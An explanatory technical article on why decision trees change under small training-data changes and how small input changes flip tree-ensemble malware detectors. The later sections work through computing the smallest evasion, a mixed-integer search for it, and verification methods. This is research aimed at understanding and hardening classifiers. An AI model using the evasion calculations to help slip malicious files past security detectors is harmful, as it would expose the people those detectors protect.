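# Instability of decision trees under small data changes, and what it means for security classifiers

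## How a decision tree is learned, and three kinds of small change

A decision tree predicts something about a record, such as whether a file is malicious, using a series of yes/no questions about the record's features. Features are measured properties, such as the file's size or its entropy, a measure of how random its bytes look. Each question sits at a node, starting with the root, and the answer sends the record to one of two nodes below. After a few questions, the record reaches a leaf, a node that holds a prediction instead of a question.

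The question at a node is called a split. A split on a numerical feature compares it with a fixed number, the threshold, as in "file entropy at most 7.2". *Decision Trees*, a manual page for the Python library scikit-learn, shows a complete tree for the iris data, a standard set of flower measurements. Flowers with petals at most 0.80 cm wide go to class 0. Of the rest, those with petals at most 1.75 cm wide go to class 1 and the others to class 2. A botanist could check this model by eye. The statistician Leo Breiman, one of the inventors of the method described below, gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction (Breiman (2001), *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*).

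A leaf predicts the most common class among the training records that reached it, and that class's share of those records serves as its predicted probability. Every record in a leaf gets the same prediction, so as one feature value rises, the prediction stays the same until the value crosses a threshold, where it may jump.

### Growing a tree from the root down

Decision trees are usually learned greedily. The learner starts with all the training records at the root, tries every feature and threshold that would divide them, and keeps the split that best separates the classes. It then does the same within each of the two groups, and so on down the tree, without revising earlier splits. CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Breiman and three co-authors set out in a 1984 book, works this way. Greedy learning does not guarantee the best tree overall. Finding that tree is NP-complete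 under several definitions of "best", so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case.

"Best separates" needs a number. CART's usual measure for two classes is the Gini impurity of a node,

I = 2p(1 − p),

where p is the share of one class among the records at the node. It is 0 when all the records belong to one class and reaches its maximum, 0.5, at an even mix. One way to read it: label each record at random, in proportion to the classes at the node, and I is the chance of getting a given record wrong. A split then scores by its impurity decrease,

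decrease = I(parent) − (n_left / n) × I(left) − (n_right / n) × I(right),

where n is the number of records at the parent and n_left and n_right are the numbers that go each way. The weights stop the learner from favouring a split that shaves off one record into a perfectly pure but tiny group. The scikit-learn manual states the rule as minimising the two weighted terms. That comes to the same thing, because the parent's impurity does not depend on the split.

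Eight records are enough to see this at work. Dwyer and Holte (2007), in *Decision Tree Instability and Active Learning*, use a toy table of car drivers and their insurance risk, sorted here by age:

| Age | Car | Colour | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Economy | Black | High |
| 21 | Economy | Silver | High |
| 24 | Sport | Silver | High |
| 26 | Economy | Red | Low |
| 37 | Sport | Red | High |
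| 39 | Sport | Black | High |
| 46 | Sport | Silver | Low |
| 62 | Economy | Black | Low |

Five of the eight are High, so the impurity at the root is 2 × 5/8 × 3/8 = 0.469. The split "age at most 24" puts three High drivers on one side (impurity 0) and leaves two High and three Low on the other (impurity 0.48). The weighted impurity is 5/8 × 0.48 = 0.300, a decrease of 0.169. The split "age at most 39" puts five High and one Low on one side (0.278) and two Low on the other (0), for a weighted impurity of 0.208 and a decrease of 0.260. Splitting sport cars from economy cars decreases impurity by only 0.031. No other split beats 0.260, so "age at most 39" becomes the root split.

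The two drivers over 39 now form a pure leaf. Among the other six, the best split is whether the car is red, with a decrease of 0.111. That leaves one red car of each class, and either the type of car or the driver's age separates them perfectly, so the learner has to break a tie. These last splits deserve little trust because they rest on two drivers. Practitioners therefore limit the tree's depth, require a minimum number of records in each leaf (scikit-learn suggests trying five), or grow the tree fully and prune it back.

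Dwyer and Holte illustrate the procedure with a different tree. It labels drivers aged 24 or under High, then labels the remaining drivers High if they have a sport car and Low if they have an economy car. This tree classifies seven of the eight drivers correctly, as does the single split at age 39, which labels drivers below it High and those above it Low. But for their example of a new driver, aged 32 with a black economy car, their tree predicts Low and the single split predicts High.

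Much of the research on instability uses another greedy learner, Ross Quinlan's C4.5. It follows the same logic, except that it scores splits with entropy, a measure from information theory, instead of Gini impurity, and can split a node into more than two branches when a feature has several categories.

### Forests and boosted trees

People who want only accuracy usually use an ensemble, a model that combines the outputs of many trees, instead of a single tree. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) defines a random forest as a collection of trees, each grown with some randomness, that each cast one vote for a class. In the version Breiman tested, the learner builds a training set for each tree by drawing records at random with replacement from the original data, so some records appear several times and about a third do not appear at all. At each node, the learner considers only a small random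 group of features for the split. The trees grow to full size without pruning. scikit-learn's *Ensembles* describes a slight variant that averages the trees' probabilities instead of counting votes. In both versions, some of the individual trees' errors cancel out.

Gradient boosting builds its trees one after another and adds up their outputs. Each leaf holds a number. A record's numbers from all the trees are summed, and an S-shaped function turns the sum into a probability. Suppose the trees so far give a malicious file a 0.7 probability of being malicious. The true answer is 1, so the next tree's target for that file is 0.3. For a harmless file at 0.2, the target is −0.2. In general, the target is the negative gradient of the loss, the function that measures how bad the current predictions are, which gives the method its name. The learner usually shrinks each new tree's contribution,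 often to a tenth or less. Boosted trees tend to be shallow, and each one depends on all those before it, whereas the trees of a forest grow independently. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) describes one of the most popular implementations, which every top-ten team in the 2015 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, had used. Another is Microsoft's LightGBM. scikit-learn's fast version, modelled on LightGBM, first sorts each feature's values into bins, typically 256 of them, so thresholds can fall only between bins.

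### Three kinds of small change

When someone calls decision trees unstable, or sensitive to small changes, it pays to ask what changed.

In a training-data perturbation, someone adds, removes or alters a few training records and runs the learner again, and the new tree differs from the old one in its splits, the labels it gives, or both. Dwyer and Holte show a case from a medical dataset on lymphography, in which C4.5 learned one tree from 106 records and a visibly different one, with another feature at the root, from 107. The extra record was picked by an active-learning method, which chooses records by their expected usefulness, rather than drawn at random. When a tree changes this much, two or more candidate splits usually had nearly equal scores.

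In an input perturbation, the tree stays the same and the record being classified changes. With the single split at 39, a driver is classified as High at age 39 and Low at 40. The tree is not retrained, so the training data affect the result only through the thresholds already learned.

The change may also be in the units, as when someone expresses age in months instead of years or rescales every feature to the range from 0 to 1, a form of normalisation. A greedy tree learner evaluates a threshold only by which records fall on each side of it, so with ages in months it divides the eight drivers the same way, at 468 instead of 39. The scikit-learn manual lists among the advantages of trees that they need little data preparation, whereas other techniques often require normalisation. But if a tree learned from ages in years is then given ages in months, even the 19-year-old, entered as 228,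 lands above the threshold and is classified as Low. This error comes from a very large input perturbation, not from instability in the tree.

A method can be sensitive to one of these changes and not to another. Ridge regression, a linear method that limits the size of its coefficients, barely changes when the training data change a little, but its result depends on the units of the features, so users normalise them first. Greedy trees don't depend on the units but can change a lot when the training data change a little. A tree that is stable under retraining can still be sensitive to changes in its inputs. If a malware detector learns the same entropy threshold of 7.2 every time it is retrained, a tiny change to a file with entropy 7.19 could still send it down the other branch.

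Breiman named the problem of small changes in training data "instability". *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) cites a 1994 study that found classification and regression trees unstable and nearest-neighbour methods, which predict from the most similar training records, stable. *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection* (Breiman, 1996) calls a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can make large changes in the models it produces, and classes CART as unstable and ridge regression as stable. This definition is heuristic and doesn't specify what counts as "small" or "large". In a 2001 essay, Breiman reported that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a tree quite different from the original, with almost the same error on test data.

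Different trees with equal accuracy had already caused practical trouble. *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, an August 1994 manuscript by Turney, describes how he and a colleague at Canada's National Research Council used decision trees to predict low yield in a manufacturing process. The process engineers read the trees to find out what was causing the low yield. They had good reasons to think that the causes stayed much the same over time, yet different batches of data produced radically different trees. The engineers lost confidence in the trees, even when Turney could show them that the predictions were accurate. This is an anecdote, but their complaint was reasonable. Turney adds that a stable learner can also be used to monitor a process, because a change in the tree then suggests that the process has changed. If the learner is unstable, the tree may change even when the process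 hasn't.

Tree models are in everyday use in security. *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018), Microsoft's own account, describes how Windows Defender caught a wave of the Emotet malware with a LightGBM model of just 20 trees. The model ran on customers' machines and classified files by the instructions they executed under emulation. Research models are larger. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) assembled a dataset of more than 3.2 million malicious and harmless files in six formats, from Windows programs to PDFs, and released 14 LightGBM classifiers with it. Their main detector caught 94.48% of the malicious test files while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It was built in 500 rounds of boosting with up to 64 leaves per tree, or up to 31,500 splits, and uses 2,568 features, including file size and entropy. Detectors of network intrusion and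 phishing can use the same method on a table with one row per connection or web page and columns such as duration, bytes sent or address length. In all of these settings, the attacker writes the file, opens the connection or registers the address, and so can influence many of the values that the trees compare with their thresholds.

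## How one changed training record can produce a different tree

At each node, the learner chooses the split with the largest impurity decrease, even if another split scores almost as well. If the best split leads by a wide margin, changing one training record lowers its score slightly and leaves the tree unchanged. But the same change can reverse the order of two splits with nearly equal scores. The learner then divides the records differently and chooses every split below that node from different data.

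### Two nearly tied splits

Suppose a node holds 100 network flows, each a summary of one connection. Fifty are attacks and 50 are benign, and the learner can split on either of two yes/no features, A and B. Feature A is "yes" for 40 attack flows and 10 benign ones. Both sides of that split have an impurity of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, compared with 0.5 at the node, so the split reduces impurity by 0.18. Feature B is "yes" for 37 attack flows and 8 benign ones, and splitting on it reduces impurity slightly less.

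Suppose a logging error changes A from yes to no in a single attack flow but leaves its label and its value of B unchanged.

| Split | Yes side (attack / benign) | No side (attack / benign) | Impurity decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original data | 40 / 10 | 10 / 40 | 0.1800 |
| B, before and after | 37 / 8 | 13 / 42 | 0.1699 |
| A, one flow changed | 39 / 10 | 11 / 40 | 0.1683 |

The change costs A 0.0117, and A was ahead by only 0.0101. B therefore becomes the root split.

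If the learner stops after one split, some predictions change too. The original tree sends a new flow with A = yes and B = no to a leaf where 40 of the 50 training flows are attacks, and labels it an attack. The new tree sends the same flow to a leaf where 42 of the 55 training flows are benign, and labels it benign. The accuracies are too close to reveal this, since the first tree is right on 80 of the original 100 flows and the second on 79.

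Given the counts above, the two trees could label anywhere from 5 to 41 of those 100 flows differently, depending on how A and B overlap. If 30 attack flows and 2 benign ones have "yes" for both features, the trees give different labels to 31 flows.

### The effect on the nodes below

With that overlap, the "yes" branch receives 50 flows when A is the root and 45 when B is, and only 32 flows are in both groups. If the tree continues, the learner chooses the next split in that branch using a group that has lost 18 of its old flows and gained 13 new ones. It may no longer choose the same feature, and a different feature would change the groups one level lower. Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, describe this as variance that passes from each split to the ones below it and grows on the way, so a slight change in an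 upper threshold can lead the learner to choose a different feature a few levels down.

Lower nodes are also fragile because they hold fewer records. With 1,000 flows in the same proportions, nine attack flows would have to change before B overtook A. But if a tree divided 1,000 records evenly at every split, each node would hold only about 31 after five levels, and the learner would still compare as many features as at the root. In a malware detector like that of Joyce and colleagues, it would compare thousands. Several features are likely to score almost the same by chance when there are so many of them and so few records. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026), which concerns trees for choosing software configurations, reports that deeper trees are less stable because finer groups are more sensitive to sampling noise.

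By contrast, Arsov, Pavlovski and Kocarev (2019) conclude in *Stability of Decision Trees and Logistic Regression* that deeper, balanced trees are more stable. They derive a theoretical bound on the expected change in a tree's error on a fresh record when one training record is removed. For a tree with v leaves, the bound is 1/v. They reason that only fresh records that land in the removed record's leaf can get a different label, and on average those make up 1/v of all records. The argument works if every split stays where it was. It covers the case where removing the record changes the majority in a leaf, but not the case where it changes the choice of a split, which has the larger effect in the flow example.

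### When a threshold can absorb the change

A yes/no feature offers only one split, so if a record moves to the wrong side, the feature's score falls. A numerical feature offers many thresholds, and the learner can often move the threshold to put the record back on the correct side.

Changing one record in the insurance table from Dwyer and Holte can either preserve or change how the root split groups the drivers. The best root split in the original table was "age at most 39", with a decrease of 0.260. If someone enters the 39-year-old's age as 41, the learner picks "age at most 41", with the same drivers on each side and the same decrease. The tree keeps its shape, and only new drivers aged 40 or 41 get a different label. If the entry is 50, this high-risk driver is older than the low-risk driver of 46, so no threshold puts the same five High drivers and one Low driver together. The best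 remaining split is "age at most 24", which lowers the root threshold by 15 years and has a decrease of only 0.169.

The rest of the tree changes with it. Below the new root, the best split on the older drivers is the type of car, whereas the earlier tree tested whether the car was red. The label for the 32-year-old with a black economy car changes from High to Low.

A feature can keep its place in the tree while its threshold moves, or it can lose its place altogether. Lu and Lee measure these separately. Their first level of stability is the probability that the learner picks each feature for a split, and the second is the spread of the thresholds once a feature is picked. Using a numerical feature mainly makes the choice of feature more stable, and only against changes that leave the records in nearly the same order.

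### How small a change is enough

Li and Belford (2002), in *Instability of decision tree classification algorithms*, define the relative sensitivity of two splits as the smallest change in the training data that can make the better split the worse one. If that change is small, they call the second split "almost as good as" the first. They argue that a tree is unstable where another split is almost as good as the winning one, because a small change is then enough to swap them. They focused on changes in the tree itself, since people use its splits to make decisions, whereas earlier research had emphasised unstable predictions.

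In the flow example, altering one flow is enough to swap A and B. A weaker candidate, with a decrease of 0.14, would overtake A only after four attack flows had changed in the same way. The number of altered flows needed is more informative than the gap between the two scores, because one altered flow closes a gap of 0.0101 in a set of 100 flows, but closing the same gap in a set of 1,000 takes nine.

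In the dissertation *Instability of Decision Tree Classification Algorithms*, Li (2001) proposes using the sensitivity of a whole tree to judge how much confidence its rules deserve and how long they are likely to remain valid as new data come in.

*Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024), a paper on deliberate changes to training data, points out that flipping one label can displace the best split even if the flip only makes another split tie with it. The learner keeps whichever of the two it tried first, so the order of the columns in a file can decide the shape of a tree.

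### From 106 records to 107

Dwyer and Holte's lymphography example shows the whole sequence on real data. Lymphography is X-ray imaging of the lymphatic system, and the records come from the UCI repository, a public collection of benchmark datasets. Dwyer, whose 2007 thesis gives the fullest account, first removed six records from two rare classes, leaving 142 patients, 18 features and two diagnoses, metastases and malignant lymphoma. C4.5 learned the first tree from 106 of these records, chosen at random. Adding a 107th record produced the second tree. According to the thesis, that record was also chosen at random, but Dwyer and Holte's slides present its addition as a step of active learning.

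The first tree has 5 decision nodes and 8 leaves. Its root splits on the number of affected lymph nodes, and a patient with more than three goes straight to a leaf for malignant lymphoma. The second tree has 9 decision nodes and 13 leaves, and its root splits on the kind of change visible in the lymph node. The number of affected lymph nodes appears only lower down, in two branches. The first tree uses four features in total, and the second uses eight. People often assume that features closer to the root are more important, so a physician who saw only the first tree would rank the factors behind the diagnosis differently from one who saw only the second.

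To check whether the extra patient was unusual, Dwyer added each of the other 35 unused records to the original 106 in turn. Of the resulting trees, 27 differed from the first one, so a changed tree was the normal result for this sample. The runs produced only six distinct trees, which is what one would expect if a few splits were nearly tied and different records tipped them in different directions. A learner that responded to every detail of every record would have produced more distinct trees.

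The dataset is small, and C4.5's splits into more than two branches quickly leave few records in each branch. Trees trained on larger or cleaner datasets may change less. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) records the root feature of many retrained trees on medical data. The most common root feature appeared in 47% of the trees for a tumour dataset, where it was the grade of the sarcoma, 60% for a thrombosis dataset and 81% for a dataset on emergency patients. In the emergency dataset, one of the splits just below the root was more consistent than the root, with the same feature in 90% of the trees. Lower splits are less stable on average, but a lower split can be very stable when no other feature separates the records nearly as well.

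### Many trees of nearly equal quality

Near-ties at single nodes produce whole trees with nearly the same error. In his 2001 essay, Breiman explained instability by observing that many different models are often "crowded together" with about the same error, so a slight change in the data makes the learner skip from one to another. He named this multiplicity the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it.

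Breiman thought other kinds of models had the same problem. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear regression, and many of these subsets usually come within 1% of the lowest error. Changing a single record can then change which subset is best, as Breiman had noted in 1996. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting points, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

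Later researchers turned the effect into a definition. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind whose error is within a small tolerance of the best one. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, write it as

R = { f in F : Obj(f) ≤ Obj(f\*) + t },

where F is the kind of model, such as all decision trees, f\* is the best model in F, and t is the tolerance. Obj(f) is the share of training records that f gets wrong, plus a fixed penalty for each leaf. Other versions exist. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) compares errors on test data and takes as its reference any model that performs satisfactorily, which helps when nobody can find the best one. The size of the set depends on all these choices, so a count of near-optimal trees means little without its tolerance.

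The Rashomon set is defined for one fixed dataset, but it also limits how much the best tree can change when the data changes. Suppose a learner always finds the best tree, and one record in 100 changes. This can raise or lower any given tree's error by at most one percentage point. The best tree for the new data was therefore at most two points worse on the old data than the old best tree, so it was already in the old Rashomon set with a tolerance of 0.02. If all the trees in that set look alike, the new tree will look like the old one. Greedy learners don't have this guarantee because they don't always find the best tree.

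Listing these sets takes a great deal of memory and computing time, even for small trees. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, present an approximate method that uses orders of magnitude less of both and regularly recovers almost the whole set. Existing algorithms also accept only yes/no features, so users must first convert numerical features using a few fixed thresholds. *ArborEnum* (2026) works with the continuous values and finds that a coarse conversion can miss good trees, important variables and disagreements between models.

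The set of equally good models is a problem for anyone who reads a tree as an explanation. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, states Breiman's conclusion that a modeller cannot determine which of many equally good models generated the data. The engineers in Turney's factory had run into this problem.

### Trees of different shape that predict alike

Two different trees can still make the same predictions. In the flow example, the trees disagreed because each had only one split. If the learner continues, the first tree splits on A and then B, and the second on B and then A, so both end with the same four groups of flows. With the overlap assumed above, the group with A = yes and B = no has 10 attack flows and 8 benign ones, so both trees label the new flow an attack.

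McTavish and colleagues call such trees predictively equivalent. To measure how often these trees occur, they listed the Rashomon set of small trees for four datasets and rewrote each tree as a logical formula that does not depend on the order of the splits. Trees with the same formula always give the same label.

| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | Trees that differ in their predictions |
|---|---|---|
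| COMPAS (re-arrest after prison) | 12,785 | 2,135 |
| Coupon (accepting a coupon) | 666 | 55 |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 4,657 |

Between 80% and 92% of the trees were duplicates in this sense, so some of the variety in a Rashomon set is only in the layout of the trees. But thousands of different classifiers remain for three of the four datasets. Layout also matters to people who interpret trees, because common measures of a feature's importance give different values for two equivalent trees.

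In retraining experiments, a tree's structure can also change more than its predictions. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) compared ordinary decision trees with artificial representative trees, which are single trees built to stand in for a random forest. Across cross-validation folds, which are overlapping portions of the same data, the ordinary trees varied much more in the features they split on, but their predictions were about as stable, or even slightly more so. Predictions can also become more stable while structure stays about as unstable as before. In *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, better settings cut the spread of prediction errors by 22%, but the structural similarity among the 20 trees for each dataset hardly changed.

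*Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (Cavus, 2026) treats the training labels as one draw among many possible ones. For example, a borrower with a 10% risk of default might default in one draw and not in another. The paper splits the resulting variance in a record's predicted probability into two parts. Leaf regret is the variance that remains when the tree's structure is fixed, and it equals p(1 − p)/n for a leaf with n records and a true class share of p. Structural regret is the variance that comes from growing a different tree. On some credit-risk datasets, structural regret was more than 15 times as large as leaf regret.

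The one-split trees for the 100 flows make that ratio plausible. For the leaf with 40 attacks among 50 flows, leaf regret is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, or a typical error of about 6 percentage points in the predicted probability. When B replaced A at the root, the predicted probability of an attack for the flow with A = yes and B = no fell from 80% to 24%. Such large changes affect the minority of records on which the competing splits disagree, and overall accuracy does little to identify those records.

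### When splits settle as data grow

More data helps because it makes the scores more precise. The impurity decrease a learner computes is an estimate of the decrease it would find with unlimited data, and its error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records. If one split is truly better than all the others, its lead will exceed the error once there are enough records. According to *Sparse learning with CART* (2020), the learned split at a node should be close to the ideal one if the node has many records and a unique best split.

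Lu and Lee prove a version of this for the common splitting criteria, with numerical or categorical features and outcomes. They show that the learned split converges to the optimal one, assuming a greedy learner, uniform random sampling and a unique optimal split. Their setting is easier than most because they use a tree to imitate a model that is already trained, so they can generate as many training records as they like. A security team can't collect unlimited records of real attacks.

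*Covariance-Driven Regression Trees* (2026) proves that thresholds also converge under a criterion used to predict numbers, again provided that each feature has a single best threshold. *Confidence sets for split points in decision trees* (2007) derives the rate of convergence when the outcome changes smoothly with the feature. The threshold's error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of records, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. A threshold can therefore keep shifting long after the choice of feature has settled.

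If two splits are exactly equally good, the learner may keep switching between them no matter how much data it gets. Lu and Lee call this split oscillation. They consider it rare and not a significant concern, since either split is a reasonable choice. That is fair if only impurity matters, but equally good splits can still label many records differently, as A and B nearly did, and the choice may matter to a person whose label depends on it.

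A common kind of tie occurs when a feature has no real relation to the outcome. All its thresholds are then equally useless, and the learner picks one by chance. *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning* (2022) shows that CART then tends to cut close to the edge of the data, which can leave one side with too few records for a good estimate even as the dataset grows. The paper's conjecture about the exact pattern implies that, with a million records, the smaller side would hold fewer than a thousand about half the time. Such splits appear low in a tree, once the splits above have captured the real differences between the classes, unless pruning or a minimum leaf size prevents them.

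A tree's performance stabilizes more easily than its structure. *Boosted decision trees* (2022), a review for physicists, notes that the different trees that small changes produce perform equally well when training samples are large enough, but their performance can vary greatly when samples are small. Cavus likewise finds that structural regret disappears once more data has fixed the structure. The amount of data needed depends on the node, and a tree grown to full depth always has some nodes with only a handful of records, however large the training set.

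## How a small change to an input flips the prediction of a fixed tree

A fixed tree applies the same splits to a slightly altered file as to the original. The splits on the path to each leaf define a box, which is a range of values for each feature. The label can change only if the alteration moves the file into another leaf's box.

Take a small malware detector with two features, a file's entropy and its number of imports, the functions it calls from system libraries. The tree has three leaves:

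| Entropy | Imports | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| at most 7.2 | any number | benign |
| above 7.2 | at most 12 | malware |
| above 7.2 | more than 12 | benign |

The tree labels a file with entropy 6 and 4 imports as benign, and would still do so if the file gained a thousand imports. It labels a file with entropy 7.3 and 4 imports as malware, but lowering the entropy by 0.1 changes the label to benign.

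### The smallest change that flips one tree

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, give an exact way to find the smallest change that flips a tree's label. For each leaf with a different label, the algorithm works out how far each feature would have to move to enter that leaf's box. A feature that is already in range needs no move. The distance to the leaf is the largest of these moves, and the answer is the distance to the nearest such leaf:

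distance(leaf) = the largest move that any single feature needs

smallest flip = the minimum of distance(leaf) over all leaves with another label

The usual perturbation budget, epsilon, lets every feature move by up to that amount at once, so a file can reach a leaf only if the largest move any feature needs is no more than epsilon.

The file with entropy 7.3 and 4 imports could move to either of two benign leaves. Lowering its entropy by 0.1 moves it to the low-entropy leaf with no change in imports, so that leaf is at distance 0.1. The other leaf requires 13 imports, 9 more than the file has, so it is at distance 9. The smallest change that flips the prediction is therefore 0.1. These distances treat one import as equal to one unit of entropy, so rescaling either feature changes them.

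An input can be close to a threshold but far from a different prediction. A file with entropy 7.19 and 20 imports is 0.01 from the entropy threshold, but crossing it only moves the file from one benign leaf to the other. To be labeled malware, the file would also have to lose 8 imports, so its distance from that label is 8. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Result in Binary Decision Trees* (Alvarez, 2004) proposes this kind of distance, from a case to the decision surface (the border between regions with different labels), as a measure of how sensitive a tree's answer is to changes in the input. A user could then see how close a particular case is to the opposite answer, alongside the tree's error rate.

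Alvarez adds that a different distance can measure how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in the tree. If retraining raised the entropy threshold from 7.2 to 7.3 and changed nothing else in the tree, the tree would now classify the same file, with entropy 7.3, as benign.

*On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extends the calculation to other distances. The L1 distance is the sum of the moves, the L2 distance is their Euclidean length, and the L0 distance is the number of features that move. The L-infinity distance is the largest single move. For the file with 20 imports, the L1 distance is about 8.01 and the L0 distance is 2. Computing any of these distances for one tree takes time at most proportional to the number of leaves times the number of features.

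### Why several trees are harder

Now suppose the detector is a boosted ensemble of two trees and calls a file malware if the sum of their scores is above zero. The original tree gives 2 in its malware leaf and −1 in both benign leaves. An added tree gives −2 if entropy is at most 6.8 and 1.5 otherwise. The totals are:

| Entropy | At most 12 imports | More than 12 imports |
|---|---|---|
| at most 6.8 | −3 | −3 |
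| above 6.8, up to 7.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| above 7.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The file with entropy 7.3 and 4 imports starts with a total of 3.5. Lowering its entropy by 0.1 flips the original tree's prediction, but the total only falls to 0.5, so the label is still malware. The entropy has to fall to 6.8 to flip the label, so the smallest change that does so is now 0.5.

The ensemble's output is also constant within boxes, but each box is the overlap of one leaf from every tree. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) calls such a set of overlapping leaves an output configuration. The two small trees here, with three and two leaves, have at most 3 × 2 = 6 of them, and only four are possible because no file has entropy both above 7.2 and at most 6.8. For 500 trees with 64 leaves each, the size of Joyce and colleagues' malware detector, there are more than 10⁹⁰⁰ ways to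 pick one leaf per tree. In most of these combinations the leaves don't all overlap, but there are too many for a program to check them all.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that unless P = NP, no efficient method can find the nearest input that flips the prediction for every tree ensemble. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. They turn each condition into a small tree that gives 1 if the input satisfies it and a negative number if not, large enough that one failure outweighs all the successes. The total is positive only if the input satisfies every condition. Finding any input with a positive score is therefore as hard as 3-SAT, and finding the nearest one is at least as hard.

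### The search as an optimisation problem

The search is hard in the worst case, but not necessarily for every model people train. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote it as a mixed-integer linear program, in which a solver minimises a quantity subject to linear constraints, with some variables limited to whole numbers.

For the two-tree detector and the file with entropy 7.3 and 4 imports, the program needs a variable for each test. Let p1 be 1 if the altered file has entropy at most 7.2, p2 be 1 if it has entropy at most 6.8, and q be 1 if it has at most 12 imports, and let each be 0 otherwise. It also needs a variable for each leaf, which is 1 if the altered file lands there: a1, a2 and a3 for the original tree, in the order of the first table, and b1 and b2 for the added tree. The solver then minimises the largest move, t, under these constraints:

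| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p2 ≤ p1 | entropy of at most 6.8 is also at most 7.2 |
| a1 + a2 + a3 = 1 and b1 + b2 = 1 | the file lands in one leaf per tree |
| a1 = p1, a2 ≤ q ≤ 1 − a3, b1 = p2 | the leaves agree with the tests |
| −a1 + 2a2 − a3 − 2b1 + 1.5b2 ≤ 0 | the total score means benign |
| 0.1p1 + 0.4p2 ≤ t and 9(1 − q) ≤ t | no feature moves by more than t |

The solution sets p1, p2 and q to 1, giving a total of −3 and t = 0.5. The program does not need exact entropy values, because only the tests' outcomes affect the score, and the optimal value for each outcome is always the one nearest to the file's own.

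The program grows in proportion to the ensemble, but the solving time can grow much faster. Kantchelian and colleagues deliberately trained one boosted model with 1,000 trees to be hard to evade, and after a day on a six-core machine the solver was still searching for the best evasion. For such cases they offer a faster approximate search for the L0 distance, which repeatedly changes whichever single feature moves the score most until the label flips. The flip it finds is not necessarily the smallest one.

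The researchers tried the exact method on images of handwritten digits, which models had to classify as a 2 or a 6. Each of an image's 784 pixels was a feature. They compared boosted trees and a random forest with linear models, a neural network and others on 100 test images that every model classified correctly. On the full test set, the boosted trees misclassified 0.25% of images and the forest 0.20%, which was about as good as the best of the other models. But the two tree ensembles were the easiest to flip on all four distances, and negligible L1 or L2 changes were enough.

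The researchers could only search approximately for the neural network and one other model, so those two may be easier to flip than they appeared. That can't explain the whole result, because the tree ensembles were also easier to flip than the linear models, and the search was exact for both. Digits are a convenient test because pixels can vary independently. The features of a real file often can't, and a combination of values that flips the label may not correspond to any working program. The mixed-integer formulation can include some of these limits. For example, one more equation can require a file to have exactly one of several types.

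### Random noise and worst-case search

A common way to test a model is to add random noise to its inputs and count how often the label changes, but the result depends on the noise as well as the model. Suppose the single tree classifies the file with entropy 7.3, and the entropy varies with a normally distributed error. The label flips when the entropy falls to 7.2 or below, so the smallest change that flips it is 0.1 regardless of the noise. The entropy falls that far about 16% of the time if the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, but only about once in 2,300 measurements if the standard deviation is 0.03.

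The difference grows when several features have to change together. Suppose a flip requires three specific features each to move at least 90% of the budget in a given direction. If noise moves each feature independently and uniformly within the budget, a feature meets its requirement 5% of the time, and all three do so about once in 8,000 trials. A test with 1,000 noisy copies of the file has about a 12% chance of finding the flip, whereas an exact search always finds it.

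Random noise is the better test for accidental errors, such as rounding or a faulty sensor, because such errors may almost never produce the worst case. The worst case matters more for a security classifier, since an attacker can choose the direction of the change and needs only one that works. An attacker with limited knowledge of the model may still fail to find the smallest such change, so the exact distance to the nearest input with a different prediction is only a lower bound on the change the attacker needs.

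### Proving that no flip exists

Verification means checking whether any input within a given budget gets a different label. Suppose each feature of the file with entropy 7.3 may change by up to 0.3, so its entropy can fall to 7.0 and its imports stay at 4. In the two-tree detector, the file's lowest possible score is then −1 from the original tree and 1.5 from the added tree. The lowest possible total is 0.5, so the label can't change within this budget.

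Adding up the lowest reachable score of every tree is fast but often too pessimistic, because there may be no single input that reaches all of those leaves. Chen and colleagues' method for ensembles builds a graph with one point per leaf and connects leaves whose boxes overlap. It then merges trees in groups, keeping only combinations of leaves that overlap, which tightens the bound. To estimate the smallest change that flips the prediction, the method adjusts the budget over about ten rounds, expanding it when it can rule out a flip and shrinking it when it cannot.

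Devos and colleagues point out that each merging step is exponentially harder than the last, so the method tends to stall after a few steps, and it produces an input that flips the prediction only if it runs to the end. Their tool, Veritas, builds a combination one tree at a time. At each step it extends the most promising partial combination, judged by the scores chosen so far plus the most extreme score still reachable in each remaining tree. This estimate never understates how extreme the final score can be, so the first combination that the plain version of the search completes is optimal.

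Veritas can also give a useful answer if it stops early. It keeps an outer bound on the most extreme score, along with the most extreme score it has actually reached using a faster, less exact version of the search. If the outer bound doesn't cross zero, no change within the budget can flip the label. If the score it reached does cross zero, Veritas has found an input that flips the label. Otherwise, the answer is still open. In Devos and colleagues' experiments, Veritas found exact solutions more often than earlier methods, gave tighter bounds when it found no exact solution, and was sometimes orders of magnitude faster.

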